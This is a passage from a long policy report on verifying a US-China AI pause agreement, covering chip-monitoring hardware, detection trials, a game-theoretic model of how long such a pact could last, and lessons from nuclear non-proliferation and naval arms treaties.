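Inspectors would also need to examine finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in a thousand at random. If a factory produced 1,000 altered devices, and testing always revealed the alteration, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If it produced 160, the number needed to break the treaty's limit, the chance would be 15%. Testing one in a hundred would raise that chance to 80%.

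A government that controlled the permissions on devices that block forbidden work could disable its rival's chips during a crisis. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger, but a government that was cheating could use its vote to protect itself. Devices that only report violations avoid this problem but leave enforcement to governments.

None of this hardware is ready to verify a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million for research on these devices in 2024. Harack is more hopeful, and argues in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to reveal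 their secrets.

A pact signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and intelligence services, and perhaps on switching off chips that nobody could monitor. Nuclear inspectors have some experience to build on, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of their tools might suit AI.

### Demonstrations that would change minds

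Rival governments could settle some of these questions by experiment. The United States and China could each hide clusters of 160, 1,600 and 16,000 chips and challenge the other to find them. If inspectors found only the largest, a pact could still guard against a sudden bid for dominance but could not enforce a limit as low as the drafted treaty's. Even if inspectors found ten clusters out of ten, their true success rate might be as low as 74%, since inspectors with that rate would still find all ten about 5% of the time.

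Another trial could test the monitoring of declared data centres. One team would secretly carry out a forbidden training run and submit false records, while another tried to catch it using taps, power meters and reruns. The cheating team should include people from an intelligence service, because a test against amateurs would reveal little about how well the system would work against a state.

The most persuasive demonstration would be a trial inspection between American and Chinese companies. Each could let the other's inspectors check a model on a jointly secured computer, using an old model so that a leak would do little harm. The inspectors would have to find planted violations, and security experts from both countries would then try to extract the model's secrets. If the inspectors found the violations and the experts extracted no secrets, both governments would have good reason to try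 the method on a newer model.

Research restrictions need a separate test. A few volunteers could secretly work on a harmless improvement to an algorithm while interviewers questioned them and dozens of colleagues doing ordinary work. If the interviewers could not identify the volunteers, a halt would have to rely on limiting chips, and governments would need to lower those limits as algorithms improved.

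## How long an agreement could last as compute grows

Inspections help the members of an AI agreement only if those members have time to detect a breakout, a secret advance meant to win a decisive lead, and act before it succeeds. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that this response window shrinks during a pause even if everyone complies. Members keep installing chips, so a government that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. Gan presents the result as a test for Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China.

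### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its central scenario, Plan A, the two governments make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown", which would spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in a year.

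*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones. The forecasters think the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The new and traced chips would all go to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies would keep training models below a ceiling that both countries raise together. During the pause, AI systems in guarded data centres would work on alignment.

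Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than that. The deal would eventually collapse. Whoever owns the hidden 1.5% of chips could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better algorithms might also let people train dangerous models on hardware too common to inspect.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the planners put the chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. That leaves about a 52% chance that it holds, which is above the 43% needed in the earlier break-even calculation, so the pact would still be worth signing. But it would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 30% to about 27%.

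### How fast a follower catches up

A lagging country advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Lawfare gives the example of the transformer, which Google published in 2017 and OpenAI then used to take the lead. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the lagging country gains less from it as the gap narrows.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower is six months behind, keeping pace with the leader at 16.7 units a month. Diffusion provides 13.3 of those units and the follower's own research provides 3.4. If the leader stops, the follower at first closes the gap at 16.7 units a month. When 50 units remain, diffusion provides only 6.6 and the follower's speed has dropped to 10. Near the end it has little but its own research. If *G* is the gap, *a* the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* the share of the gap that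 diffusion closes each month, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*

months. Here that comes to 12 months, twice the original lag.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as compute and capability grow. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. To fit both figures, Gan sets diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress at 81%, which nobody has measured directly. The lag is plausible. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier.

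In a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research, so the capability gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The time such a programme needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it starts on the first day to 8.61 months if it starts after one year and 5.74 months after two.

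### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

To test whether governments would keep such a pact, Gan models two countries that share the same values. Survival is worth 1, and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one wins outright. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and waiting subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race.

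| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and nobody responds | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring each country would rather advance. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 as well. If the chance of timely detection is *q*, a breakout is worth

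3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*,

which is no more than 2.5 once *q* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. A cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so it has to succeed more than twice as often as it fails just to break even. At a 32% chance of detection, 68% of breakouts would still succeed, but a government that weighed the odds would have nothing to gain by trying.

That is poor protection against a government that overrates its chances or likes to gamble. If findings arrive at random at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For a 32% chance, *mw* must be about 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* is then 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Inspectors would need six times that rate to limit successful breakouts to 10%.

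The AI Futures Project thinks that a covert project under Plan A would have less than a 10% chance of winning, and so wouldn't be worth starting. A reader replied that China might start one anyway, because slowing the United States would be a gain even if the project failed. But the pact itself would slow the United States, and China would put that gain at risk by cheating. With Gan's payoffs, a 5% chance of discovery would be enough to deter a covert project that had a 10% chance of success and left the pact intact if it failed unnoticed.

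### What the monitoring may cost

In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each government's payoff by 27 times *m*, the number of findings a month. Cooperating instead of racing raises the payoff by 1.5, so each government will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors reach a 32% chance of detection only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

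| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter a breakout, but they would cost more than the pact is worth, and both governments would prefer the race, which is worth 1.0. Even on the first day, the most monitoring the governments would pay for gives only a 49% chance of detecting a breakout in time.

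The next table shows how the end date moves when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed in months | Last month in which both would keep the pact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
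| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

In the matched-research case, the pact requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk under a 36-month pause by about a third, and applies the same cut to the 10% used in the payoffs. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, which makes a breakout less tempting and means both governments will pay more for monitoring, so a shorter window is enough.

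With monitoring at half the cost, a cheater could no longer catch up from month 31.8 on, because the pause in the example lasts 36 months and the scheduled restart would come first. That date therefore does not mark a breakdown of the agreement.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. If Gan's equations still hold near the end of the pause, the follower could catch up in little more than a month. Both governments would then keep the pact throughout only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

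### Rivals that are closer together

Plan A would also make the rivals more alike. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, two of the plan's principles are that companies in several countries should reach comparable capabilities and that the data centres training frontier models should publish their methods. By 2035 the United States and China might be close to equal, in which case Gan's example of a clear leader and follower would no longer describe them.

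When two countries are equally advanced, one that cheats by secretly advancing takes the lead immediately, so a pact can hold only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan measures a decisive lead in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, the two countries could never sustain a pact at the basic cost of monitoring. If a decisive lead is 12 months, they could sustain one until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

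Compute affects how long a pact could last even if China stays six months behind. Gan's follower does its own research at only 13% of the leader's speed, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute. If China used its tenth of the leader's compute equally well, its own research would run at about 32% of the leader's speed. In Gan's figures, the pact ends at month 8.0 if the follower's speed is 27% and at month 2.5 if it is 42%, so a pact with China would end somewhere between the two.

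Friedman objects that even with inspection, a deal will fail if one side won't accept how it divides the benefits. Giving China time to catch up would make Plan A attractive to Beijing but hard for Washington to accept. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much the division matters. If the leader expects 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the pact lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts less than three months.

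### The danger under each course

Gan simulates the risk of catastrophe separately from the payoffs. As in Gan's earlier paper on competing companies, the starting point is a 75% risk for a single frontier racing at full speed. The result depends heavily on what happens when the first country reaches the end of the scale, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. That country might be able to end the danger from both programmes, for instance by intervening against the other one, or the second country might continue, with weaker safety research, until it gets there too.

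| Course | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A mutual pause of 12 months is barely safer than the same pause by the leader alone. But it can continue, whereas a leader that paused alone for longer would lose its lead. If the first arrival ends the danger, extending the mutual pause from two years to three lowers the risk from 7% to 2.3%. If it doesn't, a two-year pause still leaves a 79% risk, because the follower has yet to pass through the most dangerous stage.

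Rules in one country can also raise the global risk if the other country keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when Gan ignores the follower. If the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and a rule that makes researchers work with older models raises it from 80% to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, so it spends longer at that stage while a less careful rival catches up.

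This complicates the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox report that he thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies so much on American progress that slowing the United States would also slow China. In Gan's model, the follower does slow down with the leader, but these two rules still do harm. Other national rules help. For example, the global risk falls to 41% if the leader devotes 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout.

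### The assumptions that matter most

These dates are not forecasts. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The 10%, 20% and 40% risks in the payoffs are also invented, and are much lower than the simulated ones. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart in response to a breakout. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pact holds from then until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the governments abandon the pact almost at once.

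Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and reaches the end of the scale first, at month 39.6. Breaking out therefore benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or to extract concessions. A government that cared only about finishing first would have no reason to break out, and the limit of 18.9 months would not apply to it.

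The assumption that matters most for Plan A is that a cheating government can use its whole national programme, with a growing stock of chips. Under Plan A, a government cheating in secret would have only the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed. By Gan's rule, it could then do research at about 12% of its normal speed. In the constant-speed example above, it would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12. If it could get no new chips, that time would not shrink as the pause went on, and the window would never fall to 6.89 months. A government that used its audited data centres instead would have more compute, but inspectors should notice much sooner.

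Controlling new chips could therefore help a long pause more than adding inspectors would. One commenter on *AI 2040* proposed going further and dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would then give its owner a much larger advantage. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

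In Gan's game every finding is true and public, and no government starts a race over a false alarm. Gan also treats each review of the pact separately. A government that expected the pact to end in month 19 might start cheating before then, but governments that expected to renew it many times would have more to lose by cheating.

### Measurements that would replace the invented numbers

Researchers could estimate catch-up times by recording when an American model first passes a fixed set of tests, when a Chinese model does, and how much compute each developer used. They would learn most from periods when the leading companies slow down for several months. If Chinese progress then slowed sharply too, diffusion would probably account for a large share of that progress, as Gan assumes. If it hardly slowed, a paused leader would have much less than 12 months before Chinese developers caught up.

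Governments could estimate the rate of detection from the trials described in the previous section, in which they hide clusters of chips and challenge each other to find them. If inspectors found three of ten hidden programmes within a year, the detection rate would be about 0.030 a month, just short of the 0.032 that the example needs at the start. The same trials would show what each finding costs. Friedman reports that much of the core work on inspection for Plan A has not started or is behind schedule, so for now that cost is largely guesswork. Governments would also have to decide how much avoiding a race is worth to them, because Gan's limit on monitoring depends on the ratio between that value and the cost of a finding.

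Companies could rehearse a restart to see how long it takes. In Gan's example, each month of delay shortens the pact by about four.

The size of a decisive lead is the hardest quantity to measure. One partial test would be to simulate cyberattacks by teams using a current model against defenders using models 6, 12 and 18 months older. If the attackers reliably beat only the defenders with the oldest models, equal rivals might sustain a pause for almost two years, even if monitoring cost as much as Gan assumes. If the attackers also beat defenders whose models were six months older, a pause could begin only if monitoring cost at least 13% less than Gan assumes, and could last a year only if it cost less than half as much as Gan assumes.

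## What nuclear non-proliferation shows

Plan A would have two rival governments jointly control a technology in which one of them leads. The United States proposed something comparable in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb, but the proposal failed within months. A more modest bargain, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), took effect in 1970, and nearly every country has joined it.

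### The plans of 1946

Early in 1946 the US State Department asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. Its expert advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would not be enough. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their proposal for a United Nations authority that would own the raw materials for bombs, run every dangerous plant, and supply countries with reactor fuel that the experts wrongly believed they could make useless for weapons. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

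Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, toughened it first. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end of the process, which would start with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had and then withdraw. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. Countries would destroy every bomb within three months and punish violations under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

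Suppose a completed agreement was worth 10 units to the Soviet Union, and it would lose 4 if the Americans left after the survey. The Soviet Union should then have taken part only if it saw more than a 29% chance (4/14) that the Americans would stay to the end. If a smaller first step had put only 1 unit at risk, a chance of about 9% (1/11) would have been enough. Members of an AI pact could likewise reduce their risk by exchanging a little information at a time, with each side giving something at every stage.

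The argument about the veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could take any action they considered necessary, including war, however the Security Council voted. A veto over inspections, like the one in the halt treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more serious because it can prevent the other members from learning whether anyone has cheated.

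Neither the American nor the Soviet government seems to have wanted an agreement very much. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda, and that Baruch preferred no deal to further concessions. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. When the United Nations commission voted on Baruch's plan in December, ten members supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan, although historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

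American officials also expected to stay ahead for a long time. Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, but Groves controlled the secret information and could dismiss his critics as ignorant of it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A government that overestimates its lead will undervalue a pact, and the few officials who know the secrets may be the ones who make this mistake.

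While the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet programme. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States never did so partly because the public was tired of war, officials feared a Soviet invasion of Europe, and planners didn't know where to find many of the targets. At the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 atomic bombs. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage assume that states can find and damage a rival's AI project, but in the 1940s the United States probably could not have found or damaged enough of the Soviet nuclear programme to stop it.

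### The bargain of the 1960s

*you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts that the United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had much weaker powers. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected that they would get nothing in return for accepting a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

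The final text of the NPT offered more to states without nuclear weapons. They promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections, and in return all members undertook to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The treaty recognised five nuclear states, the ones that had tested a weapon by 1967. *Is the NPT unraveling?* explains that these five had to promise to pursue disarmament because the other states were unlikely to accept the division forever. The treaty set no date for disarmament, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

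Historians disagree about how much the offer of technology mattered. Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons and also shared technology with some countries that stayed outside the treaty. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager reply that the countries that had to forgo nuclear weapons would not have accepted the treaty without the offer. Both arguments could be right, since a government can make a promise to get a treaty signed without planning to do much to keep it.

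*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes critics who contend that exchanging peaceful nuclear technology for restraint has done more harm than good. Stafford and Trager acknowledge evidence that countries receiving civil nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. But after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, which gave countries a practical reason to sign. An AI pact that offered its members technology would face the same problem, because the technology could also help a member that later decided to cheat.

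### Whether the treaty slowed the spread

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although Stafford and Trager estimate that about 40 could build them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it. South Africa built a few bombs but dismantled them before joining. The difference between Kennedy's figure and today's total is poor evidence of the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to emphasise the danger.

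Comparing members with non-members is also misleading. Suppose that in any year an interested country has a 10% chance of pursuing a weapon and an uninterested one has a 0.5% chance, whether or not it belongs to the treaty. If 65% of non-members are interested but only 7% of members are, the yearly rate will be about 6.7% among non-members and 1.2% among members. The treaty will appear to have cut the rate by more than four fifths even though it had no effect.

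Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that looked similar. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this the most credible statistical estimate so far. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

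Matching works only if researchers can measure what countries want, and governments that want a bomb usually hide that. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their result, but a factor with a smaller effect could still exaggerate it. CSIS concludes that the treaty's true effect may be impossible to identify, because membership wasn't random and few countries have acquired nuclear weapons.

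The main rival explanations are power and motive. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of American non-proliferation policy partly to military, economic and nuclear-industry strength, which let the United States change other countries' incentives, and partly to domestic agreement, which made its promises credible. Japan and West Germany could rely on American nuclear protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure in the 1970s. Many other countries had neither the money for a bomb nor an enemy that would justify one.

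These explanations can be true even if the treaty also helped, because American pressure was easier to justify when a country had broken a promise, and inspections helped Washington decide whom to pressure. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but a comparable AI agreement would be much less likely to work without a powerful enforcer. The United States and its allies have that kind of power over advanced chips, but the American dispute over an antitrust exemption suggests that they don't yet have domestic agreement.

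The timing of an agreement may matter too. A statistical study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries from starting nuclear programmes but makes countries that already have them less likely to give them up. If the same were true of AI, a pact would be better at keeping new countries out of frontier development than at getting the United States or China to stop.

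### How inspectors count nuclear material

Under nuclear safeguards, a plant's operator declares how much uranium and plutonium enters, leaves and remains, and IAEA inspectors check the records against their own measurements. Seals and cameras help reveal any movement of material between visits. The inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a first bomb.

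Nuclear inspectors also try to detect missing material before a country could turn it into a weapon. They aim to do so within about one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They allow three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because those materials take more work to turn into a weapon. The nuclear agency therefore bases its inspection schedule on the time available to respond, as an AI pact would have to.

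Counting is less exact at large plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements had an error of 1%, its records could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. This is one reason inspectors also need cameras and seals.

Iraq showed that a country could pass its inspections and still have a secret weapons programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was enriching uranium with undeclared equipment, some of it at the same complex the inspectors were visiting. After invading Kuwait, it also began a crash effort to make a bomb from its inspected reactor fuel. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* correctly states that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards,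 but war rather than inspections stopped Iraq's programme.

North Korea's case is more worrying for supporters of verification, because the inspectors found the problem. Their samples in 1992 suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea then refused the inspectors access to two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The other members had years of warning, but none was willing to risk a war that could have destroyed Seoul. Inspectors under an AI pact could likewise detect a forbidden training run that no government was prepared to stop.

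After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear work, including uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. They can therefore look for undeclared work as well as missing material. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary.

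Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. After the attacks, Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. The attacks damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium but left other governments knowing less about the uranium it already had.

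### When a leader should share

Stafford and Trager use a model to study when a leader and a laggard would keep a bargain like the NPT's without anyone to enforce it. In each period, two states can fund AI research. Research may lead to a discovery, and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any new discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, which gives its owner a lasting advantage and ends the race.

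Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both race from then on.

In one example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. The state that reaches transformative AI first gains 1 per period, and the other loses 4. The bargain holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win the race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing.

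If the leader keeps one discovery to itself, it gains 0.45 in every later period, worth about 8.6 in total when each period counts 5% less than the one before. It would lose only about 6.4 in a race against a laggard too far behind to win, because the laggard would cause accidents and the leader would lose its exclusive knowledge slightly faster. (These totals follow from the example's numbers and don't appear in the paper.) The leader will therefore keep sharing only if it also has some fear of losing the race.

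Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to keep. If the loser of the race lost 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would have less to fear from a race and would refuse to share, however large or small the gap between them. The bargain also depends on how much ordinary AI discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind may give up even without a deal, but if they are worth too much, no deal will hold, whatever the gap.

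The leader could also pay the laggard to abstain, but the gap would then grow until the leader no longer needed to pay. A laggard that foresaw this might start racing while it still had a chance. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. Sharing can work even when one side cannot monitor the other at all, if other conditions are favourable. For instance, a laggard gains less from secret research if transformative AI is probably a long way off or accidents would be very harmful.

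Stafford and Trager think the NPT fits their model. The superpowers offered civil technology because several countries were within reach of a bomb, and most other countries accepted because they were not too close to having one. The comparison is weaker for the United States and China. Non-nuclear countries gave up a weapon that five others already had, and some had a nuclear ally to protect them. China would have to let the United States reach transformative AI first and then trust it not to exploit the advantage.

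The model also shows a difficulty with Amodei's plan to negotiate with China while withholding chips to preserve the American lead. A wider lead might make China more willing to accept a deal, but it could also give the United States less reason to honor one. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for something they could keep if the Americans later withdrew.

### Chips compared with uranium

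*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers how governments could be confident that nobody was secretly carrying out unsafe frontier training runs. Controlling compute is the obvious starting point because advanced chips resemble enriched uranium. Both are physical, only a few plants can make them, and a country needs a lot of them for the most dangerous work. Inspectors can also count them and track them from the factory.

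Controlling a scarce input can also fail to stop a rival. Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that a trust set up for this purpose controlled 97% of world output. He thought the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and lacked the technology to exploit it quickly. Soviet engineers had a bomb less than four years later. Relying on control of AI chips could fail in a similar way, because China is trying to build its own chip industry and to do more with fewer chips.

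A chip's purpose is also harder to judge than uranium's. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons generally need about 90%, so inspectors can learn a good deal about what an owner could do with uranium by measuring its enrichment. The same AI chips can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within hours.

The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb has also stayed fairly stable, so the IAEA can use the same significant quantities year after year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a given AI model falls by two thirds a year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell that fast, the 25 kg threshold would drop to about 100 grams in five years. Each time an AI agency lowered its limits to keep up, it would bring more owners under inspection and start another argument about who should bear the cost.

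Software differs from uranium even more. Someone who steals a trained model can copy it as often as they like, whereas stolen uranium is enough for only a limited number of bombs. The model is also a finished product, while knowing how to build a bomb is of little use without the material. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls can slow the training of new systems much better than they can contain one that has leaked.

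Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences that make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, it is already useful throughout the economy, and its accident risks are harder to picture than a destroyed city. A country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Members of an AI pact would therefore have to give up more than most NPT members did, and would need more in return.

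The leading countries could offer other members the use of advanced AI without the means to build it. They could run the systems in their own data centres and give members access over the internet, as companies already do with customers. They could cut off a member that broke the rules, whereas a country that has learned to build reactors keeps that knowledge. But in Stafford and Trager's model, this access resembles a payment more than shared technology, because the recipient falls further behind and loses its power to object if the leaders change the terms.

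## What arms limits between rivals show

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised not to acquire a weapon they had never had. Under an AI pact, the United States and China would have to limit a technology that both are already building, so treaties in which armed rivals limited their own forces are a closer precedent.

| Agreement | What it limited | How members checked | Known cheating | How it ended | Did danger fall? |
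|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, size of cruisers | Published figures, naval attachés, spies | Several members built oversized ships | Japan withdrew at the end of 1936 | Yes, for about a decade |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Large secret Soviet programme | Still in force | Doubtful while the Soviet programme lasted |
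| Strategic arms treaties, 1972 to 2026 | Long-range missiles and bombers, later warheads | Satellites, later inspectors too | No large breach | Last treaty expired in February 2026 | Probably |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | Russia built a banned missile | The United States withdrew in 2019 | Yes, until the breach |

### Battleships

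After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great expense. At a 1921 conference in Washington, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, some of them half-built, if the others made similar cuts. The resulting treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped most new battleship construction for ten years.

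The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped a cruiser at 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a country could build, so the navies began competing to build cruisers just under the cap. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. A cap on AI training runs would probably similarly push companies towards methods it didn't limit, such as using more compute for each answer from an existing model.

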